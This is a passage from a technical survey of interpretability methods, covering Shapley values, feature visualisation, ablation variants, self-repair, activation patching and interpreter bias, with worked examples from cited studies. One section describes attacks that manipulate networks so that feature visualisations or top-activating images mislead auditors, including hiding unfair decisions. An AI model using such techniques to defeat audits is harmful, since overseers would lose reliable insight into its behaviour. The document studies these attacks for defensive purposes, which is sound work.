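LIME fits a linear formula to the outputs. If $z_i$ is 1 when part $i$ is on and 0 when it is off, $x_z$ is the resulting input and $f$ is the model, LIME chooses the weights $w$ that minimise

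$$\sum_z \pi(z)\Big(f(x_z) - w_0 - \sum_i w_i z_i\Big)^2 .$$

The factor $\pi(z)$ gives more importance to versions close to the original input. The usual method also limits how many parts get a nonzero weight, to keep the result readable.

SHAP uses Shapley values, which average over every order of switching the parts on. Let $v(S)$ be the output when only the parts in $S$ are on, and let $d$ be the number of parts. The value of part $i$ is

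$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\big(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big).$$

The sum has $2^{d-1}$ terms, so practical versions sample them.

Suppose a sentiment model scores the phrase "not bad".

| Words left on | Model's score | Linear formula |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | −0.35 |
| "not" | −0.2 | 0.15 |
| "bad" | −0.8 | −0.45 |
| "not bad" | 0.4 | 0.05 |

Switching on "bad" changes the score by −0.8 if "not" is off and by +0.6 if "not" is on, so its Shapley value is the average, −0.1. For "not", the changes are −0.2 and +1.2, so its Shapley value is 0.5. The two values add up to 0.4, the score of the full phrase. If LIME weights all four versions equally, it gives the same two values, but the table shows that its formula is off by 0.35 on each version. An error of this size shows that the effect of each word depends on the other.

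Deleting "bad" would lower the score of this phrase from 0.4 to −0.2, even though the word's value of −0.1 seems to imply that it lowers the score. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem covers such cases. As before, the way to find out what happens without "bad" is to delete it and check the score.

The blog post *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* explains how to apply these methods to language models by treating the next word as a class to predict. For its example question, "Is this the Krusty Krab?", which has eight tokens, computing Shapley values for a single output token takes at least a couple of hundred calls to the model. A six-token answer needs a separate set of eight values for each token, or 48 in total. Some companies don't reveal their models' probabilities, so an edit to the input of those models has a visible effect only if it changes the most likely token.

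### How unnatural an edit should be

Deleting tokens at random also leaves fragments that nobody would write. The model's response to them may have little to do with how it handles real questions, and a dishonest developer could train a model to behave well only on such fragments. To avoid this, the blog post describes replacing a switched-off place name with another place name. This keeps the sentence plausible, but the method then measures the effect of mentioning one place instead of another, rather than the effect of mentioning a place at all.

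Insisting too strongly on natural inputs defeats the purpose of editing them. If software replaces each digit's hue with one typical for its size, small digits stay green and large ones stay red. The shape rule and the colour rule then agree on every edited picture, so the edits can't distinguish them any better than observation alone. An edit can settle a question the recordings left open only if it produces something they lack, such as a small red digit.

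An input can be new without being strange. A red 3 looks ordinary even if no training picture contained one. New combinations of familiar parts are therefore probably the most useful edits, although someone still has to know which parts to recombine.

### Images made to excite a neuron

*Feature visualisation* takes the opposite approach and lets an algorithm design the input. It looks for the input that activates a chosen neuron most strongly:

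$$x^* = \arg\max_{x \in \mathcal{X}} a_j(x),$$

where $a_j$ is the neuron's activation and $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of allowed inputs. If $\mathcal{X}$ is a dataset, this just finds the neuron's top example. If $\mathcal{X}$ contains all possible images, the algorithm starts from noise and repeatedly changes the pixels in the direction of the gradient.

The ReLU neuron with weights 2 and −3 and bias 1, whose inputs both range from 0 to 1, has an activation of 0.5 and a gradient of (2, −3) at (0.5, 0.5). Adding 0.1 times the gradient to the input gives (0.7, 0.2), where the activation is 1.8, and further steps end at (1, 0), where it is 3. Clamping the neuron at 3 would give the same activation but leave the input and the neighbouring neurons unchanged. When the input is changed instead, the network itself computes the activation of 3, and the new input also determines the activations of the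 neighbouring neurons.

The result can still be far from any input the network receives in use. If the two inputs are always equal in real data, this neuron never exceeds 1, and no real input resembles (1, 0). The visualisation shows what the weights favour but reveals little about what the neuron does in practice. With real images, plain gradient steps tend to produce something close to noise, so researchers add constraints that make the result look more like a picture, and its appearance then depends partly on those constraints.

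In tests, people predicted an image network's responses better from natural images that strongly activated a unit than from synthetic images produced by feature visualisation. The comparison is slightly unfair to feature visualisation, which is meant for detailed study of a network's mechanisms, not quick predictions. Still, it suggests that natural examples are the better starting point, despite their own problems with labelling.

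A developer can also manipulate these images. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) adds a "fooling circuit" to an image classifier. The circuit makes visualisations of the classifier's units show arbitrary pictures, such as the Mona Lisa, but leaves its accuracy on the standard ImageNet test unchanged. This works because the search passes through images that no dataset contains, and a network can respond to those images in any way without affecting its answers on photographs.

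Using natural images doesn't remove the risk. In *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*, Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2023) retrained AlexNet to push each channel's activation on its top ten images towards zero while keeping the network's predictions the same. In the last convolutional layer, other images replaced all of the original top images that the paper shows, and accuracy fell by less than half a percent, to 56.2%. Another attack tries to make the top images look balanced between groups of people while the network's decisions stay unfair.

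All of these attacks require control of the model before the auditor sees it, so they matter less to someone studying an untampered network. They still show that networks with similar accuracy can have neurons that respond most strongly to very different inputs. An auditor who suspects unfair decisions would do better to test them by comparing the network's outputs for different groups. The attack that makes the top images look balanced doesn't change the decisions, so this comparison would still reveal the bias if the auditor knows which groups to compare.

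### Behaviour without location

Three of Khanzadeh and colleagues' 18 networks had a hidden bypass. In these networks, as in some of the others, one unit encodes the pointer's hue. But the part of the network that selects left or right does not use this unit and gets the hue through a separate path. On every ordinary picture, the unit and the path give the same hue.

Edits to the pictures led to correct certificates for all three networks. The certificates rightly implied that the pointer's hue decides which digit counts. The researchers then also allowed interventions that set the unit to a chosen value. Every rule on the list predicted that changing the unit's value enough would change which digit the network selected, but doing so had no effect.

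The procedure never ran that test, because it runs only tests on which the remaining rules disagree. With the larger limit of 1, it ended with a false certificate, and gave no warning, in 97% of the runs that allowed these interventions. Afterwards, twenty randomly chosen interventions refuted 69% of the false certificates. It seems wise to run such random checks in any study that tests only the differences between its own hypotheses.

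Recording a unit while editing the input can sometimes expose a bypass without changing the network. In a simpler version of the experiment, with only pure red and pure green ink, the pointer's unit indicated the correct size for 99% of mismatched digits, but the output depended on colour. A probe on that unit would have supported the wrong explanation. Recolouring the pointer, however, could change the output while the unit stayed the same, which proves that the output gets its information from somewhere else.

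In the version with continuous hues, the unit and the output both follow the pointer's hue, so they would change together in nearly every edit. The recordings would look much the same if the output did depend on the unit. Input edits can establish that the pointer's hue affects the answer and can rule out some claims about the model's internal parts, but establishing that this unit carries the effect requires changing the unit.

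## What ablation establishes and where it disagrees with observation

Ablation tests whether the network's output depends on a component. Recordings can't show this, and input edits often can't either, since most of them change many components at once. Ablation changes one component and lets the rest of the network react. This is a strong reason to use it, but the result also depends on what replaces the component.

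### Four ways to remove a component

Later layers still need an input, so researchers can't simply delete a component and have to give it another value. Let $M(x)$ be the model's output on input $x$, and $M(x; a)$ its output when the component has the value $a$ instead of its own. The damage is the average difference between the two,

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathcal{L}\big(M(x;a),\,M(x)\big)\big],$$

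where $\mathcal{L}$ is zero when the outputs are identical.

- *Zero ablation* sets $a$ to 0.
- *Mean ablation* sets $a$ to the component's average over a dataset.
- *Resample ablation* takes $a$ from a run on another, randomly chosen input.
- *Optimal ablation* uses the one constant that does the least damage, $a^* = \arg\min_a \Delta$. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, proposed it and find the constant by gradient descent.

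These can give very different answers. Suppose a component has the value −4 on half of the inputs and 2 on the other half, and the later layers output its absolute value, 4 or 2. We measure the damage as the squared error.

| Ablation | Value used | Output | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Mean | −1 | 1 | 5 |
| Resample | −4 or 2 at random | 4 or 2 | 2 |
| Optimal | 3 | 3 | 1 |

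Without the component, the network can't tell the two kinds of input apart, so the damage is at least 1. The rest comes from the replacement value. Li and Janson call the first effect deletion and the second spoofing, because the new value gives later layers false information about the input. No replacement that ignores the input can do less damage than the optimal constant, because a random replacement does the average damage of several constants, which can't be lower than the damage from the best of them.

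Li and Janson measured how much the choice of ablation method matters in GPT-2 small, using the kind of Mary-and-John sentences that Ferrando and Voita used. They ablated each attention head and MLP block in six ways. One was *counterfactual ablation*, which replaces a component's output with its output on the same sentence with different names, and so removes little besides information about the names.

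| Ablation | Optimal ablation's damage as a share of this method's (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean over counterfactual sentences | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Counterfactual | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, zero ablation did about nine times as much damage as optimal ablation, so most of the damage it measured was spoofing. It also ranked the components differently, so a researcher who used it to find the most important heads would get a list that only partly matched the one from counterfactual ablation.

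Ablation methods have no fixed order from mild to harsh. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, found that setting a unit to its mean activation hurt their image classifiers more than setting it to zero. This may be because a ReLU unit is off for many inputs, so later layers often receive a zero from it.

Optimal ablation can also miss a component that the model needs. If a component has the value 5 on every input, the mean, the resampled value and the optimal constant are all 5, so ablating it with any of them does no damage, even if the model would fail without that 5. Only zero ablation would reveal this. Li and Janson define importance as the information a component carries about the particular input, which is reasonable, but someone deciding whether to delete the component needs to know whether the model works without it.

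### The claim that only ablation validates a mechanism

*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* makes the firmest case for intervention. It recounts how researchers first treated attention patterns as explanations, and others then found that very different patterns could produce the same predictions. In a translation model, heads that attended strongly to neighbouring words were among the least important when researchers ablated them, while heads for rare words had lower attention weights but were essential. The review concludes that looking at attention can suggest a hypothesis but only an intervention can validate it, and it calls head ablation the strongest method available.

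The review supports this with figures that it credits to a 2019 study by Serrano and Smith. Across the heads of the language model BERT, the reported rank correlation with ablation was only 0.28 for gradient-based importance, 0.35 for attention rollout (which multiplies attention patterns through the layers), and 0.41 for integrated gradients. But elsewhere the review describes the same study as a comparison of attention weights and gradients on *tokens*, across several architectures. Because the descriptions don't match, the figures are best treated as the review's own unverified claims.

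The same caution applies to the review's statement that Jacovi and Goldberg established in 2020 that head ablation "uniquely satisfies" the criteria for a faithful explanation. According to the review, however, their framework assumes that removing one component has the same effect whether or not another is present, which is often false in neural networks.

Even accurate figures would not settle the matter, because they are based on the assumption that ablation is correct and other methods should match it. In Li and Janson's experiment, zero ablation and counterfactual ablation had a rank correlation of only 0.59, so a low correlation between gradients and ablation may be partly due to the ablation.

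The review also acknowledges that ablation mainly tests whether a component is necessary, and rarely whether it is sufficient. A more defensible position is that claims about what a component causes usually need some intervention, of which ablation is one kind. One exception is the accuracy bounds that Gross and colleagues proved from weights, which are claims about how a network behaves but don't depend on any ablation.

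### Selective neurons and important neurons

Morcos and colleagues tested whether the neurons that are easiest to describe are the ones a network needs. They measured each unit's *class selectivity*,

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}},$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation on the class that excites it most and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ its average on all other classes. A unit that averages 6 on cats and 2 on everything else scores (6 − 2)/(6 + 2) = 0.5. A unit that responds only to cats scores 1.

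They then set each unit to zero and recorded how much the test loss rose. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the rise in loss was 0.095, which is close to zero. In an 11-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, ablating highly selective units was no more harmful than ablating the others. The results were similar when they replaced selectivity with a measure that counts information about several classes.

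This result weakens the case for choosing neurons to study because their top images are clearly all cats. However, ablating units one at a time can underestimate their importance, because if two units both detect cats, removing either one has little effect. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports that a later study got the same result for single units but found selectivity mildly beneficial when it removed several units together.

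Overall accuracy can also hide the damage ablation does. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, describe a study in which ablating class-selective units lowered accuracy on some classes and raised it on others, so overall accuracy often barely changed. Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2020), in *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, ablated units in the first layer of a network that recognises handwritten Japanese characters, and accuracy fell by 30.9 points on one character and 0.4 on another. They concluded that neither a unit's activation, nor its selectivity, nor the effect of ablating it is enough by itself to establish how important it is.

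Leavitt and Morcos had a more basic objection. Ablating a unit in a finished network shows what happens to a network that learned to rely on that unit. It can't show whether the network had to learn selective units in the first place. They therefore trained new networks with an extra term in the loss,

$$\text{loss} = \text{classification error} - \alpha \cdot (\text{average selectivity}),$$

so that a negative $\alpha$ discourages selectivity and a positive one encourages it. They trained 20 networks for each setting.

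Reducing selectivity raised a ResNet18's test accuracy on Tiny ImageNet by over 2 points. A ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10 kept its accuracy when average selectivity fell by a factor of 2.5, and lost only about 2 points when it fell by a factor of 20. Raising selectivity lowered accuracy in every model. Leavitt and Morcos also checked whether the networks had merely moved selectivity from single units to combinations of units, and found that it had fallen in the combinations too.

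The experiment showed that networks *can* classify images without selective units, but each network in it was a new model, and a particular finished network may still rely on its cat detectors. Meta AI's (2020) summary for general readers therefore goes further than the evidence when it compares selectivity to a car's exhaust, which is related to the car's speed but doesn't propel it. Selectivity may also matter at some stages of training and not others. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found it important for learning in the first epochs.

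### Attention heads that match known biology

Geneformer allows a more direct comparison of observation and ablation. It is a transformer trained on gene activity in about 30 million cells, with genes as its tokens, and researchers have used its attention patterns to infer which genes regulate which others. In *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, Kendiukhov (2026) ranked all 324 heads by how well their attention recovered regulatory links from a reference database, then set the top-ranked heads to zero.

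The outcome measure used data from laboratory experiments that had suppressed 280 genes one at a time. It was the probability that the model ranked a gene affected by a suppression above an unaffected one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

| Heads set to zero | Score | Probability of so large a change by chance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.704 | |
| Top 5 | 0.704 | 0.24 |
| Top 10 | 0.704 | 0.94 |
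| Top 20 | 0.703 | 0.60 |
| Top 50 | 0.701 | 0.10 |
| 20 random heads | 0.697 | below $10^{-8}$ |
| Bottom 5 | 0.706 | 0.005 |

Removing the Geneformer heads that looked most like gene regulation had no significant effect, while removing 20 random heads had a small but clear one. Kendiukhov checked that the ablations had worked and found that zeroing the top heads changed the model's output scores 23 times as much as zeroing the same number of random heads. The top heads therefore affect Geneformer's output, but removing them makes no measurable difference to this task.

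The attention patterns added little to simple statistics on this task. Simple correlations between genes scored 0.703, and ranking genes by how much their activity varied, without using any model, scored 0.881. Adding attention to three such statistics lowered their combined score by 0.0004.

Zeroing every head in layer 14, or the MLPs in layers 13 to 15, left the score at exactly the baseline of 0.704, which is also the score for attention taken from layer 13. If the ablation runs were also scored on layer 13 attention, these changes came too late in the network to affect the score, and the result would not show whether those components matter. The same problem could explain part of the contrast with random heads. The heads that best matched known regulation were concentrated in late layers, whereas a random draw would include more early heads, whose removal affects everything downstream.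 Random heads drawn from the same layers as the top ones would be a fairer comparison.

### Scoring reading tools by intervention

Probes, lenses and sparse autoencoders describe activations in different terms, so their accuracy is hard to compare. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, compared them by using each one to edit activations. Each tool turns an activation $x$ into named features $z$. The researchers increased one feature, such as "yoga", converted the features back into an activation and let the model continue generating text from it. If the feature represents yoga, the text should now mention yoga.

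The experiments used GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, with ten topics and 210 open-ended prompts, such as "What is your favorite dad joke?". A separate language model graded how coherent each text was, and its grades agreed closely with human ratings.

The logit lens and the tuned lens did best overall. The logit lens put the topic into the text about 50% of the time and the tuned lens about 60%, and the text stayed nearly as coherent as normal. Autoencoders and probes needed much larger changes to the activation and damaged the text more. The probes gave poor control even though they had decoded the topic with 100% accuracy on both training and test data. Bhalla and colleagues think the probes had learned accidental patterns in the training sentences. They blame the autoencoders' results mostly on bad labels, such as a "coffee" feature that sometimes stood for beans. On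 the models that could follow instructions, asking the model to write about the topic worked better than every tool.

As with the Jacobian lens and its word swaps, though, the test favours tools built from the model's output vocabulary. The logit lens's direction for "yoga" raises the score of "yoga" by construction. A probe may correctly detect that a text is about yoga using a direction that records what the model has read, and such a direction needn't make the model write the word. Bhalla and colleagues found some support for this, since the autoencoders' directions were nearly at right angles to the lenses', even when both kinds of edit worked. Failing to steer the model is therefore weak evidence that a reading is false, and steering it successfully doesn't establish that the model normally uses that direction.

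The score also depends on how strongly the researcher intervenes. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) made simplified versions of a digit classifier that kept 256 of the 512 units in its second hidden layer. Asiaee then gave each unit a fixed probability of having its value replaced with the one from a run on another image, made the matching change in the simplified network, and counted how often the two networks gave the same answer.

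| How the 256 units arose | Agreement, 10% of units swapped | Agreement, 50% swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Units with the most variable activations | 99.0% | 68.9% |
| Merged units with fitted connections | 98.4% | 55.9% |
| Random choice | 95.4% | 52.1% |

All three, including the random one, look like excellent explanations with mild swaps, but none does with heavy swaps. The score also depends on how agreement is measured. In a related test with 50% swapped, Asiaee scored one simplified network at 0.674 by counting matching answers and at 0.578 by comparing the full output probabilities. A statement that an explanation is "95% faithful" is therefore incomplete without the interventions and the measure used, and it helps to know what a random explanation would score.

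Ordinary confidence intervals are too narrow when researchers check the score as results come in and stop when it looks good. Asiaee uses intervals that stay valid however often someone checks, and shows after 357 runs that a 13-head circuit in GPT-2 small recovers at least 95% of the model's behaviour on the Mary-and-John task. Three heads alone had an estimated recovery of 96.4%, against 97.2% for all 13. These intervals account for chance variation, but they can't correct for a badly chosen intervention.

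### Self-repair

Networks can also compensate for an ablation. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026) describes previous studies which found that later components of language models partly restore the output when an earlier one is removed. Researchers call this *self-repair*.

Suppose a head adds 2 to the score of the correct word, and a backup head adds 1.5 only when the first head's contribution is missing. Everything else adds 1.

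| Run | Main head | Backup | Score | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2 | 0 | 3 | |
| Main head ablated | 0 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Backup ablated | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Both ablated | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Ablating the main head lowers the score by 0.5, a quarter of what the head adds in a normal run. Ablating the backup head doesn't change the score. Someone who ablated the heads one at a time would conclude that neither matters much, although together they account for two thirds of the score.

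Direct logit attribution correctly shows from a single ordinary run that the main head contributed 2 to this output, because the method only adds up what each head wrote. But it also assigns the backup a zero, and it can't be used to predict that the score would fall by only 0.5 if the main head stopped working. To recover the 2 by intervention, a researcher can ablate the main head while holding the backup at its value from the normal run.

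Ablating components in groups also helps. In MambaVision, an image classifier that combines attention blocks with Mamba blocks (which process a sequence using a running memory), Kousar and Zia removed all blocks of one type at once. This did 3.7 to 8.4 times as much damage as the sum from removing each block alone, compared with 4 times in the example above. A large model has too many possible groups to test them all, so researchers need some idea beforehand of which components might stand in for each other.

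### Dormant pathways and editing

Self-repair makes a component look less important than it is. An intervention can also make something the model doesn't use look important. Kousar and Zia cite a finding by Makelov and colleagues that patching a direction in a language model can change the model's behaviour by activating a normally dormant pathway.

Two coordinates are enough to see how. Let the first record whether a text is in Spanish, 1 for yes and 0 for no, but suppose that no later layer reads it. Let the second be 0 on every ordinary text, but suppose that later layers respond if it rises. The model's output therefore never depends on either coordinate. Now a researcher patches along the diagonal direction $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, copying the amount of $v$ from a Spanish run, where the activation is (1, 0), into an English run, where it is (0, 0):

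$$(0,0) + \big[(1,0)\cdot v\big]\,v = (0.5,\; 0.5).$$

The second coordinate is now 0.5, and the output changes. The patched direction combines this coordinate, which affects the output but never differs between the texts, with one that differs between them but has no effect on the output. The researcher could therefore mistake it for the direction that carries the language, since it differs between the two texts and changing it changes the output.

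Here, recordings of ordinary runs would expose the mistake, because the second coordinate is always 0. Patching the two coordinates separately would also expose it, because copying the first doesn't change the output and the second is 0 in both runs. The mistake is harder to notice in a real model, where nobody knows beforehand which directions to separate.

Finding where a model handles a fact doesn't reliably show where to change it. Kousar and Zia also cite Hase and colleagues, who used causal tracing. This method damages the input, restores the original activations at one place at a time, and looks for places where this brings back the right answer. The layers it picked out did not predict which layer was best to edit when changing the fact. Tracing finds a place that the information passes through on the way to the answer, whereas an edit has to make the model give a new answer, and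 a later layer may be able to override what earlier ones wrote. Hase and colleagues' result means that a successful edit at some layer isn't good evidence that the model stored the fact there.

### An audit of head ablation in GPT-2 small

Sometimes an ablation doesn't remove what the researcher thinks it does. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found such an error while auditing existing code. GPT-2 places the outputs of a layer's 12 heads side by side and multiplies the row by one matrix, which mixes them. The code zeroed a head-sized slice of the row after the mixing, when the slice no longer corresponded to a single head.

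Removing a head before the matrix mixes the heads' outputs differs from zeroing part of the result afterward. Suppose two heads output the single numbers $a = 3$ and $b = 1$, and the matrix turns $(a, b)$ into $(a + b,\, a - b)$, which gives (4, 2). Removing the first head sets $a$ to 0 and gives (1, −1). Zeroing the first number after the mixing gives (0, 2), which doesn't correspond to removing either head, because the remaining 2 is $a - b$ and depends on both.

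Huang compared the two versions on all 144 heads of GPT-2 small. The model saw four random words, then the first three again, and had to produce the fourth. The two sets of results had a correlation of 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. The faulty code ran normally and produced a ranking, so nothing in its results would have alerted a researcher.

Accuracy also turned out to be a poor measure. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the copying examples right and 0% of a set of simple additions. Removing a head cannot lower an accuracy of 0%. Near 100%, removing a head could lower the probability of the right word from 90% to 60% without changing any answers. Huang therefore used the logarithm of the probability, which can change in both cases.

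To test the corrected method against random heads, Huang chose the five heads whose removal did the most damage on half of the examples and tested them on the other half. Removing one of them lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, which multiplies its probability by about 0.66. The average drop was 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for random heads from the same layers. None of 1,000 draws of either kind produced as large an average drop as the chosen five, so the effect is unlikely to be due to chance.

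It is unclear whether these heads do anything specific to copying. Ablating them also hurt performance on addition. The damage was 0.139 greater on copying, but random sets of heads showed at least as large a gap in about 8% of draws. In a larger rerun, the gap fell to 0.056, and random sets matched it in about 27% of draws. Three of the five heads are also in the first layer, where they can't be induction heads, because an induction head needs the output of a head in an earlier layer. They could be doing preliminary work for the copying or something that the model needs for nearly any text. Huang does not claim that the heads compute induction.

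The result for the faulty code was similar in a smaller model, DistilGPT2, but there the five chosen heads passed the specificity test. Both models come from the same family. Huang also used only zero ablation, so some of the damage may come from values that never occurred in training.

### Damage from any change of the same size

Ablating a block also pushes the network's activations some distance, and a network may be fragile to any push of that size at that place. Kousar and Zia designed a null control for this. Mean ablation of a block adds a change $\delta = \bar x - x$ to the residual stream, where $x$ is the block's output and $\bar x$ its average. The control adds the same numbers in shuffled order. If $\delta$ is (3, 0, −1), the control might add (−1, 3, 0), which is exactly as long but no longer has anything to do with what the block computed. The *content effect* is the difference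 in accuracy:

$$C = \text{accuracy under the shuffled change} - \text{accuracy under the real ablation}.$$

If removing the block's output hurts because the network needed that output, $C$ should be positive.

The test used all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. For the smallest MambaVision model, the average content effect was somewhere between −0.044 and +0.016 percentage points, so the shuffled changes did about as much damage as the real ablations. The comparison can detect a content effect when one exists, because real ablations did more damage than their controls in two attention-only classifiers. The largest gap was 4.2 points for DeiT-Small and 1.0 for Swin-T.

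This near-equality is partly due to how little damage the ablations did. Removing one block of MambaVision lowered performance by only 0.11 to 0.34 points on average, which left little room for a content effect, compared with 1.7 and 2.1 points in the two other classifiers. Relative to total damage, MambaVision's content effects were comparable to Swin-T's on accuracy and far below DeiT-Small's.

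In MambaVision, the attention blocks always come after the Mamba blocks within a stage, and the network was several times more sensitive to a perturbation of a given size at the attention positions. Someone comparing the two block types by plain ablation could conclude that attention matters more, when much of the difference is due to position.

The shuffled control may push the network in directions it never encounters, and so could do more damage than a real ablation of the same size. A block with a content effect of zero may therefore still compute something useful, but the accuracy drop from ablating it isn't evidence that it does. The group ablations support this reading, since removing all blocks of one type did far more damage than the matching shuffled changes did.

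### Which methods answer which questions

In the self-repair example, the main head is *used*, because it adds 2 to the score in the ordinary run, but it is hardly *needed*, because the score drops by only 0.5 without it. A component is *sufficient* for a behaviour if the behaviour survives when everything else under study is ablated, or if copying the component into another run produces the behaviour. These are different properties, so methods that disagree may both be right. The table shows the most that each kind of method can establish.

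| Question | Weights | Recordings, probes and lenses | Gradients and accounting | Input edits | Ablation and patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the information present? | Only what a component could respond to | Yes, if the result beats a control | No | Yes, if the recorded activation changes with the edit | Not if the model ignores it |
| Is it used in this run? | No, only possible connections | No | Partly: direct contributions and the effects of small changes | Yes for a feature of the input, seldom for an internal component | Yes, if the effect beats a matched control, but backups and dormant pathways can mislead |
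| Is it needed? | Only in very small networks | No | No, only an estimate | Yes for a feature of the input | Yes, for the chosen replacement value |
| Is it sufficient? | Only in very small networks | No | No | Yes for a feature of the input, if adding it changes the answer | Yes, by ablating the rest or patching it into another run |
| Does it hold on all inputs? | Yes, where a proof is possible | No | No | Only near the tested inputs, and only if the list of possible rules is complete | No, only for the inputs and interventions tested |

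## How the interpreter's own bias enters and what limits it

Every method compared so far leaves some decisions to the person using it, who often expects a particular answer. *Interpreter bias* is the part of an explanation that comes from the investigator's choices and expectations rather than from the network. Even an honest investigator who expects a "city neuron" will probably run text about cities, notice the cities among the top examples, and stop looking once the label seems to fit.

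### Where expectations enter

An interpreter who leaves the model unchanged doesn't have to choose which component to cut, what to put in its place, or how much to change a neuron's activation, but still has to make most of the other choices. The choices they avoid matter a great deal, as the disagreements between ablation methods showed.

| Choice | How expectations can affect it | Does leaving the model unchanged help? |
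|---|---|---|
| Concepts to look for | A probe or a list can find only what someone thought to include | No |
| Dataset | Investigators tend to pick data in which the expected pattern is common | No, except when reading weights, which needs no data |
| Examples shown | The strongest or hand-picked examples look more alike than the rest | No |
| Name | A familiar word can suggest more than the evidence supports | No |
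| Metric | Several scores and cut-offs are available, and one may favour the expected result | Partly, because no replacement value affects the score |
| When to stop | People tend to stop checking once a result looks right | No |

Investigators who only record a model's activity also rarely get results that contradict their interpretation, whereas an intervention can produce them. For example, if someone ablates a "city neuron" and the model still handles cities perfectly, the label needs rethinking.

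*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* uses a term from psychology, "researcher degrees of freedom", for the many small decisions in an analysis. Trying several options for each decision raises the chance of a false result. Suppose an investigator tests a neuron that does nothing of interest on four datasets, with five metrics for each. If each of the 20 analyses has a 5% chance of looking significant by chance, and the analyses are independent, the probability of at least one false success is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. A reader who sees only the successful analysis can't tell that the others failed.

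### One neuron with three meanings

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed how much the dataset can matter. Without changing Google's language model BERT, they gave it 624,712 sentences from four sources: questions from the website Quora, two Wikipedia collections, and novels. For each sentence they recorded the final layer's 768 activations at the marker that opens the text, which researchers often use to represent the whole sentence.

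In the Quora questions, the sentences that activated neuron 221 most strongly were questions about the meanings of songs. In one of the Wikipedia collections, they described historical events and began with dates. In the novels, they were about people taking something out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase. Someone who used only one of these sources would have given the neuron a clear label that failed on the other two.

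Two annotators then judged each set of ten sentences. They knew the source but not how the researchers had chosen the sentences.

| How the ten sentences were chosen | Sets | Both annotators saw a pattern | Only one did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest activation of a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Highest activation along a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| At random | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The annotators were mostly not imagining the patterns, since they found far fewer in random sentences. But a neuron's patterns changed with the source of the sentences, and each neuron had 2.5 different ones on average. The annotators also found patterns for random directions as often as for neurons, so finding a pattern for a neuron is no evidence that BERT uses that neuron as a unit. AlexNet may be different, because randomly rotating its units greatly reduced the number of concepts they matched.

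Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to geometry. BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, and sentences from each source occupy their own region. Suppose the activations have only two coordinates, the first of which is the neuron's activation. The second is around 5 for Quora questions and around −5 for sentences from novels. If the neuron's highest activations in both sources are about 3, the top Quora questions are all near (3, 5), so they resemble each other and might all be about songs. The top sentences from novels are all near (3, −5) and resemble each other in some other way. The same neuron value then goes with two different themes, and neither theme has to become more common as the neuron's activation rises.

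Some meanings did carry over between sources. The researchers sorted each source into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less frequent from group to group. This held for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs within one source, and for 1.9% in all four. The 1.9% is small, but chance alone would produce 1.7% in a single source and almost none in all four.

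The annotators were another source of error. One recorded 23 patterns in 40 sets, while another recorded 40 in 25 sets. They didn't all see the same sets, so these rates aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that the number of patterns recorded depends a lot on the annotator.

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets. This takes little extra work and would have caught the error with neuron 221, just as a second set of images exposed unstable labels in ResNet18. It won't catch an error that every dataset shares, and the investigator still chooses the datasets.

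### Plausible features in untrained networks

A label can also describe a feature correctly and still mislead people about what the network has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on several versions of the Pythia models, an open family with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters:

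- the trained model;
- the model with all its weights replaced by random numbers that had the same mean and variance;
- the same, but with the trained embedding and unembedding matrices kept;
- the model as it was before its first training step;
- a control, in which the trained model received fresh random noise for every token, so that a word never looked the same twice.

The study sampled 100 features from each autoencoder for each version. The language model Llama 3.1 70B wrote a description of each feature from examples, then judged whether marked words in other examples fitted the description. For the largest Pythia model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control was near chance. The random versions scored relatively poorly for the smallest model, but the gap between them and the trained versions narrowed as the models grew.

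Random networks can have describable features because a word always enters the network as the same vector. Random layers change this vector, but the result is much the same each time, so an autoencoder can still find a direction for the word. In the model before training, one feature was correctly described as active on the word "papers", but this does not show that the network had learned anything about papers.

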